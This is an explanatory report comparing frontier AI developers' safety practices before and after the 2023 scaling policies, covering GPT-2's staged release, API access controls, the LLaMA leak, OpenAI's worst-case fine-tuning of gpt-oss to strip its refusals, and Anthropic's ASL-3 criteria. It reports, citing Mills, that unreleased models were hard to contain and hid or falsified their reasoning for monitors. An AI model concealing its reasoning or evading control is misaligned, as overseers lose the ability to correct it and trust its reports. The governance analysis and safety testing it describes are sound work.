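# Frontier AI developers' safety practices before and after the first scaling policies of 2023

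## The two periods and how to compare them

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a frontier system as a highly capable model that can handle a wide variety of tasks and that matches or exceeds the most advanced models in existence. The standard therefore rises as models improve, and a model that met it in 2020 would be unremarkable today.

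Since about 2019, frontier AI developers have tried to keep their models from doing harm by releasing some models gradually, keeping others on their own servers, hiring outsiders to attack them before launch and setting up internal boards to review them. On 19 September 2023 Anthropic went further and published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a promise to tie the development of stronger models to tests for dangerous capabilities and to safeguards that match the results. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar documents. Such documents are called safety frameworks or scaling policies.

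People disagree about how much the first scaling policies added. Some think they turned loose habits into rules with consequences, while others think they only named and documented work the companies were doing anyway. Both views could be right about different practices, so a useful comparison has to consider each practice separately.

### Weights and access

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to produce answers. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its developer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access that a company can offer. At the most closed level, outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. A company can also offer the model only inside a particular product, such as a chat application. With access through an application programming interface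 (API), outside programs send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers, while the weights stay with the developer. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further for their own purposes, without giving them the weights. Anyone can download open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4, and the most open releases also include the training data and code.

The step from API access to open weights matters most for safety because developers cannot reverse it. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a file, which Bengio and colleagues think does deter many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep them and pass them on. A developer can fix a flaw in an API model for every user at once, but with open weights it can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain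 the model to undo its refusals, without being monitored. A company therefore needs to find dangers before it publishes the weights, whereas it still has options if it discovers one three months after an API launch.

### Chronology

| Date | Developer | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI | Announces the text generator GPT-2 and at first withholds the largest version |
| June 2020 | OpenAI | Offers GPT-3 through an API and keeps the weights |
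| March 2023 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-4 with a system card, a public report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards |
| July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others | Make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Publishes the first RSP |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Publishes its Preparedness Framework, marked "Beta" |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
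| May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Agree at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Turns on the stricter safeguards that its RSP requires for more dangerous models |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Replaces the RSP with a rewritten third version |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Announces a pause in the general release of new advanced models |

September 2023, when Anthropic announced the first RSP, is a convenient dividing line, but the exact date differs by developer. Google DeepMind had no framework until eight months later, so its practices in early 2024 came before its own policy but after the idea was public. The White House commitments were published two months before the first RSP, so whatever they already covered belongs to the earlier period.

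The policies also changed during the later period. Anthropic keeps a dated list of its revisions, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, is the ninth version. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document on how its practices fit new laws, but said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

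Most of these revisions were small, but Anthropic's third version was a major change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original RSP set capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) divided this into plans it will pursue whatever its competitors do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It explained that one developer acting alone might find the safeguards for the highest levels impossible to achieve. Any statement about what "the frameworks" require therefore needs a date, since a claim about promises to pause can be true of 2024 but misleading about late 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the November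 pause in an essay and explained it as a way to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

### What a framework contains

The usual definition comes from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a web page of 26 September 2023. METR, which then went by the name ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities. On its definition, an RSP specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with the protections it has now. It also specifies the conditions under which going on, either with releasing models or with building stronger ones, would be too dangerous until the protections improve. METR wanted five components in a good policy:

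- limits: the observations about a model that would show it is unsafe to continue;
- protections: the measures needed to contain the risk;
- evaluation: procedures for catching early warning signs;
- response: readiness to pause if capabilities pass the limits and protections cannot catch up quickly;
- accountability: ways for staff and outsiders to verify that the company does what it promised, and to stop it from quietly rewriting the promise.

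The first frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same basic structure. Each company names a few ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and describes the level of ability at which a model would become dangerous in each. Each commits to testing its models for signs of that ability and responding with tighter protection of the weights and stricter controls on use. Each also sets conditions for halting if those measures fall short, and expects to revise the document as it learns. The weakest shared part was outside checks. When METR first compared the documents in August 2024, it found that all three companies said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

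By December 2025, twelve developers had published frameworks, and California had passed a law, Senate Bill 53, that would require large frontier developers to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine elements and counts how many of the twelve frameworks include each.

| Element | What it covers | Developers, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
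| Model weight security | Protection against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of a model's dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When to stop releasing a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When to stop building it | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When tests happen and how often | 9 |
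| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updating | How and when to revise the policy | 12 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have all nine elements. The elements common to all twelve developers are safeguards on products, some internal oversight and a habit of revising the rules, all of which a company could have had in 2021, before the first scaling policies. Three or four of the twelve leave out thresholds and conditions for halting, which are central to METR's own definition. The count is also limited as evidence because METR recorded what the companies wrote rather than what they did, and its entry for Anthropic refers to version 2.2, which the company replaced two months later.

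### Five questions, three labels

Alaga and colleagues built their rubric to grade frameworks, from A to F, on whether they would keep risk acceptable and whether companies will comply. That is a question about quality. Novelty calls for a different set of questions, and the same ones for the earlier and the later form of a practice:

1. Did the company do this before it had a framework?
2. Did it write the practice down and make it public?
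3. What triggered it?
4. What followed from a bad result?
5. Who could overrule it?

The question about triggers is whether a rule or the company's discretion determines when it tests a model. Before 2023 a company could test whenever its managers thought it wise, so there was little basis for calling a test late. Anthropic's first RSP required tests at least every three months, which made it possible to identify a lapse. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. The lapse was trivial, and Anthropic responded by loosening the rule, extending the interval to six months.

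The questions about bad results and overruling belong together, because a consequence binds only if the people who want to launch cannot waive it. No framework rules out exceptions entirely. Anthropic (2023) required its board to approve any change to the RSP after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body. It also anticipated loosening the policy substantially in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. METR suggested that developers might reserve the right to continue if competitors' work posed an unacceptable danger, provided they told their staff, their board and the authorities that their own work was no longer safe.

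The answers yield three labels.

A practice is **continued**, even under a new name, if the company did the same thing before, with the same scope, trigger and consequence, and the same people could overrule it.

**Extended** means that an older practice now covers more models or risks, starts at a fixed point instead of at someone's discretion, or has a binding consequence.

**New** means that no document from before the framework shows the practice in any form.

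If a company only publishes a practice it already followed, the practice counts as continued rather than extended, because the work inside the company hasn't changed. This is a judgement call, and someone who highly values public promises might disagree, since outsiders can hold a company only to what they can read. Recording publication separately at least preserves that information.

An invented case shows how the labels work. In 2021 a company, Fernley, has two chemists spend a week trying to get its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The head of product, who decided to hold the test, reads the chemists' memo and launches the model on schedule. Nobody outside the company hears about the test. In 2024 Fernley publishes a framework under which chemists test every model that takes at least four times as much computing power to train as the last one they tested. If they obtain usable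 instructions, the company holds the model back until its filters block those instructions, and only the board can make an exception.

Fernley already tested its models before the framework, so the practice is not new. It is "extended", because a fixed rule now triggers the test instead of one manager's choice, a bad result delays the launch, and the power to overrule has moved up to the board. If the framework had stated only that experts examine models before major launches, at the company's discretion, the practice would be "continued", even if the wording were new. If Fernley also promises to stop training its next model when the chemists succeed, and its older papers contain no similar promise, that promise is "new". A single framework can contain all three kinds of practice, so the labels apply to practices, not whole documents.

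### Why the line between the periods is blurred

From 2019 to 2023, developers had little obligation to record their safety work, and much of it left no public trace. The frameworks widened this gap in the evidence by requiring more documentation. Anthropic's first RSP, for example, called for a designated officer to report to the board every quarter and for the company to publish test results where possible. The same amount of work therefore leaves more traces after 2023 than before, which biases the comparison towards "new". In the chemists' example, an outsider who never saw the 2021 memo would wrongly call the 2024 test new. A missing record does not prove that a practice was absent, and one dated memo would be enough to change a label.

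The idea was also circulating before anyone published a policy. Anthropic described its commitments as written in the spirit of a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. A week later METR wrote that it had been consulting with several parties, and cited public remarks on responsible scaling by a California state senator and by Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary. It added that several companies had already committed, through the White House, to testing whether their systems could replicate themselves. METR now dates the concept to its own work in 2023, which seems fair for the name and the combination of parts, but less so for every individual part.

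Anthropic was open about restating existing work in its first RSP. It wrote that it had "previously committed to" many of the measures for its current models. These included model cards, rules on acceptable use and training models to refuse harmful requests. Before the policy took effect, the company had already tested a model similar to Claude 2 for dangerous biological knowledge and worked with the Alignment Research Center on tests of autonomous behaviour. It described the biological tests it was planning for stronger models as a more systematic version of its recent red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model). This description comes close to classifying the planned tests as "extended" in the terms above. OpenAI (2023) likewise introduced the Preparedness Framework as a product of its experience with "iterative deployment", which means releasing models step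 by step and learning from their use.

Companies' accounts of their own past deserve some suspicion, since every developer wants to appear to have been careful all along. Anthropic's admission that much of its new policy is old is more credible than most, because a company announcing a new policy has little to gain by saying so.

The overlap also makes it hard to tell who influenced whom. OpenAI published its policy three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind eight months after. Anthropic counts this among the successes of its policy and may be right, but ARC Evals had been talking to several parties by September 2023, and companies that draw on the same advice will produce similar documents whether or not they read each other's.

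## Releasing a model in stages or holding it back

A developer worried about a finished model can delay publishing it or publish a weaker version first. Companies did both long before any of them had a safety framework. The best-documented early case is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 but did not publish in full until that November.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. It could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, although users often needed several tries for a good result. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing.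 OpenAI therefore published a much smaller version and withheld the large model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment, said it might be wrong and promised to discuss it again in six months.

The announcement contained no schedule for releasing the larger versions. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that OpenAI had switched in May from withholding the model to what it called a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions with time between them to look for harm. OpenAI later described the whole nine months as a staged release, which makes the process sound more planned than it was.

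| Date (2019) | Parameters | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Published a technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs from all four sizes and shared the two larger models with research partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a first report on its findings and a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published the full model and a detector for its text |

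The sizes come from OpenAI's full report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The company's earlier posts listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Synced (2019) reported the final release the same day.

Between stages, OpenAI watched for misuse and asked four academic partners to study the models. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the text the models generated. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the models, and the University of Oregon studied their biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect generated text after someone had retrained the model on a particular subject.

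OpenAI staff monitored forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but nobody writing code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to press coverage of the launch, and it had declined by mid-May. They conceded that their method would probably miss the most capable actors, such as groups working for a state.

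The Cornell results showed that people found the text fairly convincing. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked those GPT-2 samples from a larger batch, which made the model look better. The Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, then repeated the work with an automatic process, which is closer to how a spammer would operate. In November OpenAI reported that readers gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers who noticed factual errors explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

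Detection worked less well than OpenAI wanted. A simple classifier was 88% accurate on text from the smallest GPT-2 model but only 74% accurate on text from the largest. Guessing would be 50% accurate. A stronger detector reached about 95% on the largest model, but OpenAI thought a working system would need between 99.9% and 99.99%. If a detector with 95% accuracy makes mistakes equally often on human and machine text, a website that screens a million genuine posts will wrongly flag 50,000 of them. At 99.99%, it will wrongly flag 100. Anyone trying to avoid detection could also retrain the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one basic detector fell from about 84% to 76%.

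Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for each ideology.

These findings did not clearly support release. Readers believed the model's text, detectors fell short of OpenAI's own standard, and extremists could adapt the model. OpenAI still released the full model, mainly because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and because the model's text was only slightly more credible than that of the version already public. But a developer that compares each model only with the previous one can miss a large total change made up of many small steps, none of which seemed big enough to stop at.

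OpenAI had also not decided in advance what credibility score or detection rate would stop the release. For the May stage, it listed the factors it had considered, including how easily people could use the model, how soon others might copy it and how much demand there was for good uses, but did not explain how it weighed them. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they had found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication. Four years before Anthropic published its safety framework, they called for something similar, writing of an "urgent need to develop principled decision-making frameworks".

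### Replications and critics

Staged release delays access to a model's capabilities only until someone else publishes an equivalent model. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large as the biggest GPT-2. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking with researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, of Brown University, published theirs, partly to show that it could be done.

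Others copied OpenAI's caution. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington at first held back the large versions of GROVER, a model that writes and detects fake news, and the company Hugging Face decided not to release some of its internal models. In August OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2, but by November others had released larger ones.

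Many researchers thought OpenAI had no need to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers a day after the announcement as largely negative. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to attract media attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research can progress sustainably only if researchers consider how people might misuse what they release.

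In November OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule, even though larger models were already available, to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release that developers of more powerful models could learn from. That is a reasonable defence of the procedure, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 itself was dangerous. The critics were probably right that OpenAI overestimated the immediate danger, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because OpenAI searched for misuse while only the smaller models were public. Its findings cannot show what would have happened if it had released everything in February.

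By 2023 staged release was a recognised method. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists it among the ways to release a generative model and describes a case in which it failed. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

### GPT-4 and the first Claude

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions, including tests by outside experts. It took that long partly because of "acceleration risk", the possibility that a launch might make competitors hurry and lower their safety standards.

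OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how different launch plans would affect this risk. They expected that waiting another six months or running a quieter publicity campaign would reduce it. It is unclear whether the forecast affected the launch date. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published the month after the launch, OpenAI gave a more general reason for the wait, which was to better understand the model's capabilities, benefits and risks. It added that future models might need longer.

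Caution alone does not account for all seven months before GPT-4's release. OpenAI continued to train the model during that time, both to refuse harmful requests and to give more accurate answers, and a company would do some of that work before selling any product.

Anthropic faced a similar decision that same summer. Perrigo recounts in *Inside Anthropic* that the company, which then had about 50 employees, had just trained a chatbot far more powerful than anything its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had seen. Amodei thought releasing it could make the company rich and famous, but he was so worried about the consequences that Anthropic held it back. On a podcast in February 2026, he said that releasing Claude might have started an arms race and left too little time for safety work. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as calling the choice "very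 commercially expensive".

NDTV dates the launch of Claude 1 to March 2023, the same month as GPT-4. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and the race Amodei feared had begun without Anthropic. Anthropic's delay may still have postponed the race by a few months. These accounts were given after the event and suit a company that presents itself as the careful one, but Anthropic did sacrifice the chance to be first.

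Both companies worried about how a release would affect their competitors. Tests for dangerous capabilities cannot measure that effect, because even a harmless model can start a race among developers if it impresses enough people. Neither company published a standard in advance for how long to wait, so outsiders could not judge whether either had waited long enough.

### gpt-oss and the worst-case tests

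On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had planned to launch in July, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release to allow more safety tests and gave no new date. Like the delays in 2019 and 2022, this one was at OpenAI's discretion, but this time the company had a written standard to test against.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model counts as "High" if it gives novices enough help to create known biological threats. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) states that OpenAI could then deploy only models rated "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. By 2025 the framework required safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from highly capable models.

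Safeguards offer little protection once a model's weights are public, so OpenAI had to ask how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone tried to make it as harmful as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tested this on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

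The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. The team then trained one version for biology, using a web browser, expert data and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It trained another for hacking on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into software to find a hidden piece of text.

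In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one test and did worse than o3 on the others. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High. All the models in the comparison were weak at troubleshooting experiments. In one test, scientists described laboratory procedures they had used themselves, with an error added, and asked what had gone wrong. No model reached 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates.

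The version retrained for hacking scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add to the biological danger posed by open models overall. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the retrained model scored on average about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model. Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, were released during the testing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), these were advanced enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly raised the level of dangerous biological ability available to the public.

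Waiting made the release easier to justify because competitors raised the baseline in the meantime. Wallace and colleagues saw that if each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than what is already available, a series of open releases could reach the High level without any single release standing out. The GPT-2 decision had the same weakness. A fixed level protects against this because it does not change when competitors improve.

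The tests had limits. Most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for the skills an attacker would need. The training sets were small and the tools simple, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model. An attacker could also try to restore the dangerous biology content that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. OpenAI did not retrain the other open models it used for comparison to be harmful, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become.

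Even so, the fixed standard improved the decision. In 2019 Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2, but OpenAI had never decided how it should respond to such a finding. If the retrained gpt-oss had reached High, OpenAI would have found it very hard to reconcile an open release with its own framework. That result was a realistic possibility, because OpenAI had recently treated ChatGPT Agent, which runs on the company's servers, as High in biology. The standard also lets critics dispute specifics, such as whether the biology tests were too easy or the imagined attacker had too few resources. With GPT-2 they could only disagree with OpenAI's overall judgement.

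However, the standard covers fewer harms than OpenAI considered in 2019. Fake news, impersonation and abusive posts, which were central to its fears about GPT-2, fall outside the three categories the framework tracked in 2025. A model that was excellent at propaganda but poor at biology and hacking could therefore meet the standard.

### Models that stay inside the company

In late 2026, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether some models should ever be released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

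Employees and outside researchers were mainly debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use, perhaps offering outsiders some of the benefits through specialised products for science or business, or stop training stronger models altogether. Insiders disagreed about whether the safety problems were fixable. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. A spokesperson for Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models.

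Recent events support Anthropic's reply. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) notes that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the hack. Companies also use their unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A model that can do research at that level and has access to a company's computers can cause harm even if it is never released.

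Keeping a model internal also gives up the main benefit of releasing in stages, which is that outsiders can study each version and adapt to it, as OpenAI intended when it published GPT-2 gradually. A company's own tests may not make up for this, because Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them.

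Anthropic's spokesperson also said the company had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more security work. Unlike a delayed launch, a delay before training also reduces the risks of internal use. Six days after Mills's report, Anthropic announced its pause in general releases.

### How the practice changed

In April 2023, before any framework existed, OpenAI described releasing new systems to a gradually widening group of people. Developers that restrict a new model to chosen users still follow this approach.

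Holding a model back until it passes safety tests extends an earlier practice. OpenAI could delay GPT-2 or GPT-4 for as long as it liked and for any reason it found convincing. Its later framework calls for safeguards before release if a model reaches a defined level of ability in biology or hacking. The worst-case tests on gpt-oss also extend earlier work. Six years before, Middlebury researchers had retrained GPT-2 to test how it could be misused, but they had fewer resources and there was no agreement on what would happen if the tests found a danger.

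Developers have continued to hold models back for broader reasons, such as fear of a race or doubts about control. Amodei made such a judgement in 2022, and the employees in Mills's report were arguing over a similar one. In their replies to Mills, neither of the two companies named a level of ability at which it would keep a model internal.

The power to overrule a release decision changed least. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering report. OpenAI later consulted outside reviewers METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang on its methods for testing gpt-oss. They made 22 recommendations, which OpenAI was free to decline, and it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly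 urgent.

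## Access through the developer's servers instead of published weights

A developer that offers a model through an API instead of publishing its weights can decide who gets an account and what they may build, filter requests and answers, keep logs, and close the accounts of people who break the rules.

Each of these controls will miss some abuse, but one can catch what another misses. A fraudster may get through sign-up but then stand out in the logs by requesting 10,000 near-identical emails a day from one account. The developer can close that account and tighten its filters for everyone else the same afternoon.

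### GPT-3 and the first access rules

OpenAI used all of these controls for GPT-3. It launched the API on 11 June 2020, seven months after publishing GPT-2 in full. The API began as a private beta, and developers had to request access. Early users included Reddit and the Middlebury Institute, which had studied how extremists might use GPT-2.

A developer with a GPT-3 account still had to pass a "production review" before offering a product built on the model to the public. OpenAI (2020) asked who would use the product, how risky it was and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. The reviewers also considered how open-ended the product was, because a tool that writes any amount of text on any subject is more useful to a spammer than one that only summarises recipes. Developers could make approval more likely by having a person check the output, or by limiting its length and subject.

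OpenAI cut off access for harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It also cut off applications with too few protections against misuse by their users, so its customers had to help police their own users.

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI (2021) ended the API's 17-month waiting list and opened access to developers in all supported countries, which it said progress on its safeguards had made possible. Cuba, Iran and Russia were among the countries still excluded, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). OpenAI continued to review applications before launch and monitor use, and it gave developers a free content filter. Its list of prohibited content included hate, malware and attempts to influence politics. Adult content was also on the list because OpenAI's system could not reliably separate harmful from acceptable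 cases. The company intended to relax some bans as its filters improved.

The announcement did not say how accurate the filters had to be before OpenAI could end the waiting list. OpenAI decided that they were good enough, and outsiders had no standard for checking that decision.

### What OpenAI learned from misuse

By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, many of them in ways it had not prepared for. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had designed its rules and detection tools mainly around the risks it anticipated, such as misleading political content, but then encountered spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies.

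OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's answers, because past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. When it let a few customers generate longer text, it found the caps had little effect on rule-breaking. It came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk.

OpenAI's experience is good evidence that API access works as a safety measure. The company was wrong about how people would misuse its model, learned this by monitoring use, and changed its rules. With GPT-2, it could only search forums for signs of misuse. But OpenAI's account covers only the misuse it caught, and it published no estimate of how much it missed. It also admitted that it was sometimes slow to act where it lacked a clear policy.

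The company admitted users to its image generator, DALL·E 2, more gradually. It began in April 2022 with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users (OpenAI, 2022). By mid-May, users had made more than three million images. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed violations in about 30% of the flagged cases, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible. Even if users had downloaded or shared every image, there would have been at most about 1,500 flags and 450 confirmed violations, few enough for people to check each one.

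OpenAI then admitted up to 1,000 people a week. A paid beta in July brought in more than a million users. When OpenAI ended the waiting list in September, its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported over 1.5 million users making more than two million images a day. The early violation rate came from a small, selected group who knew they were being tested, so it was a poor guide to how a million paying members of the public would behave.

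In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold language models, wrote these practices into joint principles. They recommended that developers publish rules against misuse and enforce them with rate limits, content filters, monitoring and approval of applications before launch. They also called for thorough evaluation of models, documentation of known weaknesses and public disclosure of lessons about misuse. The three competitors had agreed on most of the controls that developers use today fifteen months before the first RSP. But they did not specify which models needed which protections, or what a developer should do if its protections failed.

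### Safety practice or business model

OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API over open weights. First, an API would bring in revenue. Second, its models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used the weights anyway. Third, an API would let it respond to misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that the company had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology to businesses. VentureBeat reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 by March 2021.

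Keeping a model behind an API is weak evidence of caution, because a company with no interest in safety would also have kept the weights private. It is hard to charge for something that people can download free. Such a company would also have needed accounts and usage records to bill customers. Rate limits had a commercial use too, as OpenAI found when the ones it had set to curb spam also helped customers control their spending.

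The evidence for a safety motive is stronger where the rules cost OpenAI money. Through production review, OpenAI delayed paying customers and rejected some uses, and its bans on political and adult content kept it out of those markets. The waiting list is more ambiguous evidence, because a company short of computing power might also want one. OpenAI also cited safety when it chose the API in 2020, so the reason was not added years later.

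Control over access later proved useful against serious attackers. OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and said it could not have done so if the weights had been public. OpenAI wrote this for a US government inquiry into open weights, in which it had a commercial interest, but the technical point is sound. The hackers could still have moved to another company's model.

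Both motives were probably real, and both were reasons to keep the weights private. They conflict over measures that turn away or annoy customers. A company under competitive pressure will be tempted to weaken those measures first, so that is where a binding rule would add the most.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried a compromise in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers, approving applicants case by case. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the release as a way for researchers without large computing budgets to study such models. Within days, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and, as CyberScoop reported, copies spread quickly across the internet.

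Vetting people is a weak protection when each of them receives a complete copy of the weights. Suppose a company approves 1,000 researchers and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights. If their choices are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A developer can cancel a password that an API user has shared, but Meta had no way to recall LLaMA's weights after they leaked.

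In June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how many people Meta had approved for access to LLaMA and whether it had considered offering an API instead. They complained that LLaMA would write a message from someone posing as a son in need of money, a request that ChatGPT refused. Better refusal training would not have helped much once anyone could retrain the model. The senators also acknowledged that openness allows a larger community to find and fix flaws, and that concentrating the technology in a few firms could stifle competition.

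### What Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required

Anthropic's RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-2 deployment standard called for a usage policy, training models to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of abuse and channels for reporting problems. Much of this was already familiar to GPT-3 customers in 2021.

ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first used it in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. Version 2.2 of the RSP, then in force, required the company to show that its measures were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the seven criteria for showing this.

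| Criterion | What Anthropic had to do | Nearest OpenAI practice, 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Map the ways an attacker could cause a catastrophe with the model | Risk analysis before release |
| Defence in depth | Build several layers of protection | Application review, filters, rate limits and monitoring |
| Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Red-teaming without a stated pass mark |
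| Rapid remediation | Fix breaches before they meaningfully raise the risk | Reviews of incidents and closure of accounts |
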